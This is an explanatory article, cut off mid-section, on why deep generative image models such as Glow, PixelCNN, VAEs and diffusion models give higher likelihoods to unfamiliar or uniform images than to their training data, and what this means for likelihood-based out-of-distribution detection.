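# Why generative models give their highest density to images they never produce

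## Densities, likelihoods and detecting unfamiliar images

An image-generating neural network trained on pictures of clothing gave a completely black image the highest probability density of any input tested, but networks of this kind do not generate such images. Related networks trained on clothing give higher densities to handwritten digits than to their training images, and those trained on animals and vehicles give higher densities to house numbers. Checking for low density is therefore not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar images.

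These networks are generative models, which learn from a collection of examples and then produce new ones that resemble it. Many can also score how well an existing image fits what they have learned. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported the unexpected scores for several types of model. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, divide the puzzle into two questions, and an answer to one may not answer the other. The first is why a model gives high density to images unlike its training data, and the second is why it never generates those images.

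Most of the experiments use four public collections of small images. FashionMNIST contains greyscale pictures of single garments, and MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. Images in both measure 28 × 28 pixels, so each one is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of the digits on houses. Images in these two measure 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers each. Every number is an integer from 0 to 255. Because the sizes match within each pair, an experimenter can train a model on FashionMNIST and test it on MNIST, or train it on CIFAR-10 and test it on SVHN. Images from the same source as the training images are called in-distribution, and all others are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

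### Density and probability mass

Suppose that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1, and never falls outside that interval. Its density inside the interval is 10, because the total probability must be 1 and 10 × 0.1 = 1. A probability of 10 would be nonsense, but a density of 10 is not. To obtain a probability, one multiplies the density by a width: the quantity falls between 0.02 and 0.03 with probability 10 × 0.01, or 10%. Where the density $p$ varies from place to place, integration takes the place of multiplication, and the probability of a region $\Omega$ is

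$$P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p(x)\,dx.$$

A region's probability mass is the density integrated over that region, and it determines how often samples land there. A single point has no width and therefore no mass, however high its density. Densities also depend on the unit of measurement. For a length, a density of 10 per metre becomes 0.1 per centimetre, although no probability has changed.

For a model of FashionMNIST, a point is one complete image and a region is a set of images with a 784-dimensional volume. How often the model generates something close to an image depends on both the density there and the volume of the surrounding region. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the density at one image has no interpretation as a probability. They follow custom in calling its logarithm a log-likelihood, but also note that in statistics the likelihood strictly measures how well a set of parameters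 accounts for the data.

### Training, pixel noise and bits per dimension

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the densities of the $N$ training images as high as possible. The joint density of independent images is a product, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n;\theta).$$

Maximizing likelihood is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true data distribution $p^*$ to the model, which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. This divergence equals the average negative log-density that the model assigns to the data, minus the entropy of $p^*$, which does not depend on $\theta$. Only training images appear in the likelihood sum. The rest of the space affects the fit through the requirement that the density integrate to 1. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge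 (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, illustrated one consequence by fitting a single Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to data drawn from several. The fitted Gaussian gave no data point an extremely small probability, but it put a good deal of mass where there were no data.

A model of continuous values can score arbitrarily well on images with integer pixels, even test images, without learning anything about clothing. It could place a narrow spike on each of the 256 possible values of a pixel. If the spikes share the probability equally and each has width $w$, the density inside them is $1/(256w)$, which grows without limit as $w$ shrinks.

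The usual remedy is dequantization: before training, one adds to every pixel value a random number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. A stored value of 37 becomes some number between 37 and 38. Each integer now owns an interval of width 1, and an image $x$ of $D$ pixel values owns a unit cube. The mass that a density $q$ assigns to this cube serves as the probability of the stored image:

$$Q(x) = \int_{[0,1)^D} q(x+u)\,du.$$

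Theis and colleagues show that the quantity training maximizes, the average of $\log q(x+u)$ over the noise, is a lower bound on $\log Q(x)$, the log-probability of the integer image. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Suppose the density over one pixel's interval is 0.8 in the left half and 0.2 in the right half. The mass is 0.5, whose base-2 logarithm is −1, while the average of the two log-densities is about −1.32. The two values are equal when the density is flat across the cube. Since $Q(x)$ cannot exceed 1, narrow spikes in the density can no longer raise the score without limit. Nalisnick and colleagues added noise to the inputs when training all the models they reported.

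Researchers usually divide the result by the number of pixel values and report bits per dimension (BPD):

$$\text{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}.$$

Lower BPD means higher likelihood. A model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST averaged 2.958 BPD on clothing images held back from training. Multiplying by the 784 pixels in an image gives about 2,319 bits, or a density of roughly $2^{-2319}$. For the discrete probabilities $Q$, the average negative base-2 log-likelihood is the average number of bits per image that a suitable lossless code would need. Without compression, each pixel takes 8 bits and the whole image takes 6,272. Small differences in BPD correspond to large differences in density. If two 28 × 28 images differ by one BPD, their densities differ by a factor of $2^{784}$, about $10^{236}$.

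BPD figures are comparable only if they use the same pixel scale. Dividing all pixel values by 256 shrinks each integer's interval to a width of 1/256 but leaves its mass unchanged, so the density rises by a factor of 256 per pixel. BPD computed from this density is exactly 8 bits lower, so one has to add 8 bits back before comparing.

### How four kinds of model produce a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a list of numbers of the same length, which training shapes to look like a draw from a standard Gaussian, with density $p_Z$. To generate an image, one draws Gaussian noise and runs the network backwards. To score an image, one runs it forwards and applies the change-of-variables formula:

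$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the log-density of the noise that corresponds to the image. The second, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around the image when it maps pixels to noise. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the function $f(x) = 10x$ stretches the interval from 0 to 0.1 over the interval from 0 to 1, where the density is 1. The formula needs the volume term because that density must be multiplied by the stretching factor of 10 to recover the original density of 10. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives the general rule that density rises where a transformation brings points closer together and falls where it spreads them apart.

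For an arbitrary network of this size, the determinant would take a lot of computation, so designers build flows from layers that make it easy to compute. An affine coupling layer splits its input in two, copies one part unchanged, and uses that part to calculate how to scale and shift the other. It adds the sum of the logarithms of the scaling factors to the volume term. *Glow* (2018), the flow most common in this literature, also has layers that mix the channels at every position with the same small matrix $W$. On a grid of height $h$ and width $w$, each of these layers adds $h \cdot w \cdot \log|\det W|$.

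A flow gives the exact density at any point, apart from rounding. For an integer image, it still gives only a lower bound on the log-probability, because noise is added to the image. In *Flow++*, Ho, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied how far this bound falls below the true value. Uniform noise works best with a density that is flat over each unit cube, which a smooth neural network has difficulty producing, so they trained a second flow to choose the noise. In a CIFAR-10 comparison that they stopped before the models had converged, using uniform noise instead worsened the score by about 0.127 BPD. Their finished model scored 3.12 BPD when they estimated each image's probability from one noise sample and 3.08 when they used 16,384.

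A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image in two steps: it draws a short list of hidden numbers $z$, the latent variables, and a decoder network turns them into a distribution over images. The likelihood of an image is therefore an integral over every $z$ that might have produced it, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, and no practical method computes this integral exactly. Instead, an encoder network proposes plausible values of $z$ through a distribution $q(z \mid x)$, and the model reports the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

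$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right].$$

The shortfall is exactly the KL divergence between the encoder's proposal and the true distribution of $z$ given the image, as *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) states. Drawing several values of $z$ and averaging the ratio $p(x,z)/q(z \mid x)$ before taking the logarithm can reduce it. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) proves that using more samples never loosens this bound. The estimate converges to the true log-likelihood as the number of samples grows, but *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) warns that the method works poorly in high-dimensional latent spaces. Since the shortfall can differ from image to image, a higher bound for one image does not strictly prove a higher likelihood. This is one reason Nalisnick and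 colleagues concentrated their analysis on flows.

Autoregressive models avoid the integral by treating an image as a sequence. PixelCNN, the usual example, predicts each pixel value from the values before it and multiplies the predictions together:

$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

If an autoregressive model predicts each value in an image as a list of 256 probabilities, one for every possible integer, then multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual values gives the exact probability of the stored image, rather than a density, without added noise or a bound. Generation is slow because the model must produce the values in order. The distinction between these models and flows is not sharp. *Closing the Dequantization Gap* (2020) treats PixelCNN as a single-layer flow and identifies a class of flows for which the discrete probability can also be calculated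 directly.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image. At each noise level, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which the log-density of the noisy images rises fastest. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows these estimates. The random process has a deterministic counterpart, an ordinary differential equation that carries noise to images along smooth paths. Kamkari and colleagues explain that this makes a diffusion model a continuous version of a flow, with its own change-of-variables formula. A computer can only solve the equation approximately, so the resulting likelihood is an estimate. It is also possible to compute a lower bound on the likelihood, and *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) reports both figures for its models. Diffusion models need dequantization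 too. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) points out that training adds Gaussian noise to each image while the usual evaluation adds uniform noise, and that this mismatch worsens the measured likelihood.

### Rejecting inputs of low density

The idea of using densities to recognize unfamiliar inputs is older than any of these models. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed the difficulty of showing that neural networks in industry would stay reliable in routine use. One likely source of errors was inputs that differ greatly from the training data. He described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and demonstrated it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

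The rule, in the form that Le Lan and Dinh attribute to Bishop, accepts an input $x$ if $p(x) > \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. One chooses the threshold $\lambda$ so that the accepted region contains a set share of the probability mass, such as 95%. With a trained model, a simple way to do this is to score held-out images from the training distribution and set $\lambda$ so that 5% of them fall below it. A classifier using this rule would not label any image that the rule rejects.

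The expectation behind the rule comes from normalization. Training raises the density at the training images, and because the density must integrate to 1, it has to fall somewhere else. It seems natural that it would fall at images unlike anything in the training set. A model trained only on animals and vehicles would then assign a low density to an image of a house number, even without being trained to do so.

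Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out that Bishop's proposal assumes the alternative to the training distribution has constant density over a large area. The best test of whether an input came from the training distribution or the alternative uses the ratio of their densities at that input. Dividing by a constant does not change the order of the scores, so under Bishop's assumption the test needs only the density of the training distribution.

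Researchers judge such a detector across all thresholds using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-distribution images the detector accepts against the share of OOD images it accepts as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting half. Suppose three in-distribution clothing images have log-densities of −3, −5 and −6, and two OOD digit images have −4 and −7. The clothing image scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A perfect detector reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score OOD images higher than in-distribution ones.

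## Measurements: which images trained models score highest

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then used each to score images from datasets it had not been trained on. They used a smaller version of Glow that would fit on a single graphics processor, and it performed almost as well as the original. Their CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.46 BPD on test images, against 3.35 for the full-sized version (lower BPD means higher likelihood). The table shows the averages they reported.

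| Glow trained on | Images scored | Average BPD |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| | All-black image | 0.339 |
| | Random pixels | 8.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| | Uniform grey image | 0.589 |
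| | Random pixels | 15.773 |

### Unfamiliar datasets

The FashionMNIST model scored handwritten digits 1.125 BPD lower on average than clothing test images. Over 784 pixels, this difference is 882 bits, which corresponds to a density about $2^{882}$ times as high for the digits. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 BPD, or about 3,302 bits over 3,072 pixel values.

A few extreme images can distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the scores of individual images. In both experiments, the whole distribution of scores for the unfamiliar images was shifted towards higher likelihoods. Overfitting does not explain the result either. An overfitted model would score its training images much better than new images of the same kind, but the difference was only 0.056 BPD for clothing and 0.078 BPD for CIFAR-10.

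When two models score the same images, the model trained on that kind of image gives them the higher likelihood, as expected. A Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on MNIST averaged 1.262 BPD on MNIST test images, compared with 1.833 for the model trained on clothing. A model trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 BPD on house numbers, compared with 2.389 for the CIFAR-10 model. The unexpected ranking appears when one model scores two kinds of image.

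The same thing happened with larger and more varied training sets. Glow trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. Glow trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of object, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories) than to ImageNet. The difference was large for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR sets. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same behaviour in RealNVP, an earlier flow that also uses affine coupling layers. They note that Choi and Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow at about the same time.

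Swapping the training and test datasets removed the problem. Glow trained on MNIST gave lower likelihoods to clothing than to digits, and Glow trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers. Digits therefore scored higher than clothing whichever of the two the model was trained on, and house numbers likewise scored higher than CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that rejects low-density images would work for a model trained on digits but fail for one trained on clothing, so testing it in only one of these cases would give a misleading impression of its reliability.

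Only some unfamiliar datasets score higher than the training data. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) scored twelve datasets with models trained on CIFAR-10. One of these models, a later version of PixelCNN called PixelCNN++, averaged 2.21 BPD on CIFAR-10 test images. It gave higher likelihoods to SVHN (1.19), FashionMNIST (0.83), MNIST (0.55) and Omniglot (0.43), a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. It gave slightly lower likelihoods to CelebA faces (2.42) and photographs of traffic signs (2.51), and a much lower one to random noise (8.22).

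In the same study, detectors that used likelihood as the score had an AUROC of only 0.083 on SVHN with both PixelCNN++ and Glow, so a house number had a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image in more than nine of ten random pairs. On traffic signs the AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.609, a little better than guessing. Both models separated random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly.

### Attempts to remove the effect in Glow

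Stopping training earlier would not have prevented the unexpected ranking in a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues tracked the BPD of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images during training, and SVHN had the lower BPD throughout, by a fairly constant gap.

They next considered whether the problem came from relying on one set of trained parameters. Averaging several separately trained classifiers is known to reduce overconfidence on strange inputs, so they trained five Glow models from different random starting points and averaged the densities:

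$$p(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} p(x;\theta_m).$$

The distributions of scores barely changed, and SVHN still had higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images.

This average is a weak safeguard against high densities, because one model giving house numbers very high densities would keep it high even if the other four did not. The average is at least one fifth of the highest of the five densities, so its base-2 logarithm is at most about 2.3 bits below that of the highest. The gap between the two datasets is over 3,000 bits. The experiment rules out this simple averaging as a remedy, but not every way of comparing several models.

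Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN again scored higher than CIFAR-10.

### Uniform images

In the Glow experiments, the models gave their highest likelihoods to images of a single uniform colour. The FashionMNIST model gave the all-black image 0.339 BPD, which is 2.619 BPD lower than the average for clothing test images, or about 2,053 bits over the whole image. The CIFAR-10 model gave 0.589 BPD to a medium grey image, in which every colour value is 128. Over the whole image, that is about 8,832 bits lower than the average for CIFAR-10 test images.

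Nalisnick and colleagues credit two earlier papers with noting that generative models often give their highest likelihoods to constant inputs. The first, by Sønderby and colleagues (2017), was about super-resolution, which reconstructs a detailed picture from a small one. The second, by van den Oord and colleagues (2018), presented Parallel WaveNet, a system that synthesizes speech. Nalisnick and colleagues measured the effect alongside the scores of whole datasets and drew attention to what it means for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

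Random pixels scored far worse. A uniform distribution over all possible images would give each one exactly 8 BPD, since each pixel value has 256 equally likely settings. The FashionMNIST model gave random pixels 8.686 BPD and the CIFAR-10 model gave them 15.773. Both scores are worse than 8, so the models had learned that their data do not look like noise. Their densities do fall for some unfamiliar images, as the normalization argument suggests, but not for black or grey ones.

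The table has only one uniform image for each model, so it does not show how black compares with other shades under the FashionMNIST model. "Highest" here means the highest among the inputs tested, and an untested image might score higher.

Serrà and colleagues tested a wider range of uniform images, each filled with one random colour. These images had the highest average likelihood of all twelve datasets under both Glow and PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ gave them 0.25 BPD on average. The AUROC for telling them from CIFAR-10 images was 0.006 for PixelCNN++ and 0.024 for Glow, so a CIFAR-10 image outscored a uniform one in fewer than three of every hundred pairs. The high score of the grey image was therefore not limited to one shade or to flows.

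### Whether the models generate these images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, state that the FashionMNIST model "is never observed to generate all-black images". They also state that the CIFAR-10 model is never observed to generate images that look like SVHN. Both statements are observations about samples, given without a count of the samples examined.

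Their earlier paper prints a selection of generated images, again without giving the total number produced. According to the caption, these images came from the versions of Glow with a constant volume term. The 0.339 BPD for the all-black image came from the ordinary version, so the printed images are not direct evidence about the model that produced that score.

A small set of samples can easily miss a rare image. If none of $n$ independent samples is black, then with 95% confidence the model generates black images at a rate below about $3/n$. For ten thousand samples, that bound is about 0.03%. Inspecting that many samples can show that black images are uncommon, but it cannot distinguish a rate of one in a million from a rate so low that the model would never produce one in practice.

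### Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same ranking of datasets in a VAE and a PixelCNN. Score distributions in the paper show that both types of model gave higher likelihoods to MNIST than to FashionMNIST after training on FashionMNIST, and to SVHN than to CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-10. They measured black, grey and random images only with Glow, so their results do not establish that a VAE or a PixelCNN gives an all-black image its highest likelihood.

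Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, made a more direct comparison by training all three types of model on each dataset and scoring uniform images as well as the usual test sets. Their uniform images had random intensities, so the averages below cover many shades, not just black.

| Trained on | Images scored | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
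| | MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| | Uniform images | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| | Uniform images | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

All six models gave digits or house numbers a higher average likelihood than their own test images. All three types of model trained on CIFAR-10 gave uniform images the highest likelihoods in the table, but of those trained on FashionMNIST, only Glow did. The FashionMNIST VAE and PixelCNN scored uniform images more than 1 BPD worse than clothing, so a detector based on likelihood might have rejected them.

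The VAE's figures are lower bounds, which may be especially far below the true values for a plain grey image if the encoder was trained only on clothing. This error cannot explain the PixelCNN result, because PixelCNN's probabilities are exact.

The average of 4.21 BPD could also hide large differences between shades. FashionMNIST images have black backgrounds, so the training data contain many black pixels and far fewer large areas of medium grey. In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021) scored uniform images ranging from black to white. The likelihood under a VAE trained on FashionMNIST followed a U-shaped curve, high at the black and white ends and low for the greys between them. Similarly, among real clothing images in the test set, those with the highest likelihoods had many black pixels, and those with the lowest had many intermediate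 greys.

Much of this curve comes from how the VAE turns the decoder's output into a likelihood. The decoder in this experiment described each pixel with a continuous Bernoulli distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Chauhan and colleagues calculated the likelihood each uniform image would receive if the decoder reconstructed it perfectly, and the resulting curve was nearly identical to the one they had measured. Two images can therefore receive different likelihoods because of brightness alone, even if the VAE reconstructs both without error.

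Chauhan and colleagues found a U-shaped curve even in a VAE, trained on CelebA, whose decoder assigns a separate probability to each of the 256 pixel values. Such a decoder should not have this bias, because it could give any value a probability close to 1. In practice, it concentrated its probability on the correct value for nearly black or nearly white pixels but spread it over neighbouring values for medium greys, which left less for the correct one.

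The choice of decoder distribution also changed the effect of contrast. The continuous Bernoulli VAE gave higher scores to high-contrast images, whereas the VAE with 256 separate probabilities gave higher scores to low-contrast images because it reconstructed them better. *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) also reports that the severity of the problem in VAEs depends strongly on the decoder distribution. A result from one VAE may therefore not apply to another trained on the same images.

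VAEs trained on FashionMNIST score uniform black images higher than uniform grey ones, and very dark clothing higher than other clothing. The U-shaped curve covers only uniform images, so it does not show how the all-black image ranks against the clothing or digit test sets. The evidence that the all-black image scored highest of all inputs tested comes from the Glow measurement.

### Diffusion models

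The experiments above scored images that the researchers had chosen in advance. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, instead searched for images of high density. In response to a suggestion that some diffusion models produce good pictures because they avoid images of low likelihood, they asked what would happen if a sampler aimed for the highest likelihoods.

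Their method changes the last part of the generation process. A standard random sampler moves from noise towards an image according to

$$dx = \left(f(t)\,x - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right)dt + g(t)\,dW,$$

with time $t$ running backwards from pure noise to the finished image. The functions $f$ and $g$ set the schedule for adding and removing noise. The score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, pulls the image towards higher density, and $dW$ is a small random disturbance. The new sampler follows this equation down to a chosen noise level and then drops the random disturbance. From there on, the score pulls the image towards higher density and nothing scatters it.

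The ordinary differential equation used to compute a diffusion model's likelihood also has no random term, but it uses only half of the score term, which is the amount that preserves the distribution of images when no noise is added. Keeping the full term pushes images into regions of higher density than ordinary samples reach. For Gaussian data, this method would lead almost exactly to the most probable finished image for a given noisy starting point. Photographs are not Gaussian, so Karczewski and colleagues had to test whether the method still worked.

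Karczewski and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, took noisy images at several noise levels, and produced one high-density image and 512 ordinary samples from each. At every noise level tested, the high-density image had a higher density, given the noisy starting image, than all 512 samples. Unlike the Glow papers, this experiment gives a sample count for the claim that ordinary sampling does not reach the highest densities. By the same $3/n$ rule, 512 samples put the rate of exceptions below about 0.6% for each starting image. Karczewski and colleagues also compared overall likelihoods for several models and settings, and the high-density images had higher likelihoods in all cases.

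What these images look like depends on the noise level at which the random disturbance stops:

- At high noise levels, they tend to be blank.
- At moderate noise levels, they resemble cartoon drawings, with simple shapes and little texture.
- At low noise levels, they look like blurred photographs.

Karczewski and colleagues found this pattern with models trained on photographs of faces, churches and ImageNet's many categories. None of the training sets contained cartoons. In the higher-resolution models, the blurred images had the highest likelihoods, but the cartoons also scored higher than ordinary samples. The search was approximate, so images with higher densities may exist.

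Karczewski and colleagues confirmed the effect of blurring with a simpler experiment. They blurred test photographs of faces by different amounts, using 192 images at each of seven settings, including one with no blur. Blurring always increased the likelihood, and stronger blurring increased it more. They also cite Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2024), who found that placing a grey patch over part of an image raised its likelihood under a flow-based model.

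These likelihoods are estimates, but different methods produced similar rankings for ordinary samples. Karczewski and colleagues compared their new estimate with the likelihood from the ordinary differential equation on 512 samples from each of two CIFAR-10 models, and found correlations of 0.996 and 0.999. An error in one estimator is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although this check did not cover the high-density images.

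### Brain recordings

A similar ranking appears in data other than images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) studies electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software that helps diagnose patients from these recordings can fail if a hospital uses different equipment or settings, so detecting such changes automatically would be useful.

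Bomatter and Gouk trained continuous flows, which use a differential equation to turn noise into data, on two large clinical EEG collections. The Temple University Hospital Abnormal EEG Corpus (TUAB) covers more than 2,300 people, and the Chung-Ang University Hospital EEG dataset (CAUEEG) covers 1,122. The models received two-second segments from 19 electrodes, sampled 100 times per second. They then altered test recordings in ways that could occur by accident and checked whether likelihood could separate the altered segments from the originals.

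One alteration imitated a mismatch in sampling rate by resampling a segment to 125, 150 or 200 measurements per second and then keeping only as many measurements as the model takes as input. At 200 per second, one second of brain activity fills two seconds of the model's input, so a wave that repeats ten times a second appears there as one that repeats five times a second. This makes the signal stretched and smoother. All three settings raised the likelihood, and 200 per second raised it most. The AUROC on TUAB was 0.369 at 125 per second, 0.275 at 150 and 0.143 at 200.

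The table gives the AUROCs for likelihood at the strongest setting of each alteration. Changes of reference electrode had no natural order of strength, so for those it shows the version that used the electrode at the top of the head.

| Alteration | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 200 measurements per second | 0.143 | 0.056 |
| Removing fast activity, above 15 cycles per second | 0.016 | 0.007 |
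| Removing slow activity, below 8 cycles per second | 0.367 | 0.291 |
| Shuffling all the electrodes | 0.823 | 0.879 |
| Changing the reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.992 |

Removing fast activity reversed the ranking even more completely than resampling did. On CAUEEG, an unaltered segment scored higher than a filtered one in fewer than 1% of pairs. Likelihood worked much better for detecting shuffled electrodes, where each signal is intact but in the wrong place on the head. It also worked well for detecting signals measured against a different reference. The models were therefore sensitive to some important features of the recordings, but a user who did not know which fault to expect could not rely on low likelihood to reveal it.

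Bomatter and Gouk also looked at the unaltered test segments with the most extreme scores. Completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods, and segments with large electrical disturbances had particularly low ones. Like the uniform images, the flat segments have almost no content, but they were real examples from the test data, so their high scores do not show that a model can give high likelihoods to data absent from its training distribution. The evidence for that comes from the resampled and filtered recordings.

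More training data did not correct the ranking. Bomatter and Gouk started with 125 segments from 25 people in TUAB, then gradually added people or segments per person. When they tested the models on recordings resampled to 200 measurements per second, the AUROC for likelihood fell as the training set grew, so a shortage of training examples did not cause the altered recordings' high scores in this experiment. They tested only one dataset and one type of alteration, so the trend may not hold elsewhere.

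## Calculation: how the highest-density image can go unsampled

One image can be more probable than any other and still almost never appear among a model's samples, if there are enough other images. This can happen even in a very simple model with no neural network.

### Independent pixels

Suppose that a model generates 28 × 28 images using only black and white. It chooses the colour of each of the 784 pixels separately, with probability 0.6 for black and 0.4 for white. The probability of a whole image is the product of the probabilities of its pixels, so an image $x$ with $k$ black pixels has probability

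$$P(x) = 0.6^{k} \times 0.4^{784-k}.$$

Changing any white pixel to black multiplies an image's probability by 1.5. The most probable image is therefore all black, with probability $0.6^{784}$, or about $2^{-578}$.

The model almost never produces the all-black image, because on average only 60% of the pixels, about 470, turn out black. An image with that many black pixels looks like random speckle and has a probability of about $2^{-761}$, lower than the all-black image's by a factor of about $2^{183}$. However, about $2^{761}$ images have roughly this probability, and together they account for nearly all of the total probability.

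The table groups images by their number of black pixels. The probability that a sample belongs to a group is the probability of each image in the group multiplied by the number of images in the group.

| Black pixels | Probability of each image | Number of images | Probability of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | $2^{-578}$ | 1 | $2^{-578}$ |
| 783 | $2^{-578}$ | 784 | $2^{-569}$ |
| 700 | $2^{-627}$ | $2^{381}$ | $2^{-246}$ |
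| 600 | $2^{-685}$ | $2^{611}$ | $2^{-74}$ |
| 470 | $2^{-761}$ | $2^{756}$ | $2^{-5}$, or about 3% |

An image with a single white pixel is only two-thirds as probable as the all-black image, but there are 784 such images, so the model is about 523 times as likely to produce one of them as to produce the all-black image. As more pixels turn white, the number of possible images grows faster than the probability of each one falls, until about 470 black pixels remain. Below that, the number of images keeps rising for a while, but too slowly to make up for the falling probability of each one.

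The number of black pixels in a sample has a standard deviation of about 14, and about 99.7% of samples have between 430 and 511. The all-black image lies almost 23 standard deviations above the average. Even together, all the images that are at least 95% black have a probability of only about $2^{-381}$. The least probable image, which is all white, has a probability of about $2^{-1036}$ and does not appear in samples either.

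The model is still more likely to produce the all-black image than any other single image. The expected wait for an exact copy of one speckled image, chosen in advance, would be about $2^{183}$ times as long as the wait for the all-black image. Nobody would notice that the speckled image was missing, because countless others look just like it, while very few look like the all-black image.

### A Gaussian in 784 dimensions

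With continuous pixel values, volume takes over the role of counting. A Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions has density

$$p(x) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The density is highest at the mean and falls in every direction. In their paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of such a Gaussian centred on a grey image with every pixel at 128. Samples from it never resemble the grey image.

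The squared distance of a sample from the mean is the sum of $d$ squared deviations, one for each pixel. Each averages $\sigma^2$, so the sum averages $d\sigma^2$, and the distance is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A sample would land near the mean only if almost every pixel were unusually close to grey.

The same result follows from comparing density with volume. A thin shell at distance $r$ from the mean has a volume proportional to $r^{d-1}$, so the distance of a sample has a density proportional to

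$$r^{d-1}\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The first factor rises steeply with distance, while the second falls. Their product peaks at $\sigma\sqrt{d-1}$, which is almost $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ when $d$ is large.

For a 784-pixel image, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28. About 95% of samples lie between $26.6\sigma$ and $29.4\sigma$ from the mean. The density at the mean is $e^{392}$, or about $10^{170}$, times the density at a distance of $28\sigma$, but the region near the mean has so little volume that samples almost never land there.

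Consider the chance of landing within half the usual distance, $14\sigma$. Halving the radius of a 784-dimensional ball reduces its volume by a factor of $2^{784}$. The density at $14\sigma$ is higher than at $28\sigma$ by a factor of $e^{(28^2-14^2)/2} = e^{294}$. Combining the two factors gives

$$2^{-784} \times e^{294} \approx 10^{-108.3}.$$

Multiplying volume by surface density only roughly estimates probability, but here the Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability of extreme values, gives exactly the same number. The true chance is therefore below $10^{-108}$. In one dimension, by contrast, about 38% of samples fall within half a standard deviation of the mean.

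This geometry also helps explain the high-density diffusion images that Karczewski and colleagues found. If the data were Gaussian, their sampler would move toward the centre, while ordinary samples would scatter at a distance from it.

### The typical set

In both examples, nearly all samples have a log-probability or log-density close to the average for samples. Information theory makes this precise using entropy, the average negative log-probability of samples from a distribution:

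$$\mathbb{H}[p] = \int p(x)\left[-\log p(x)\right]dx.$$

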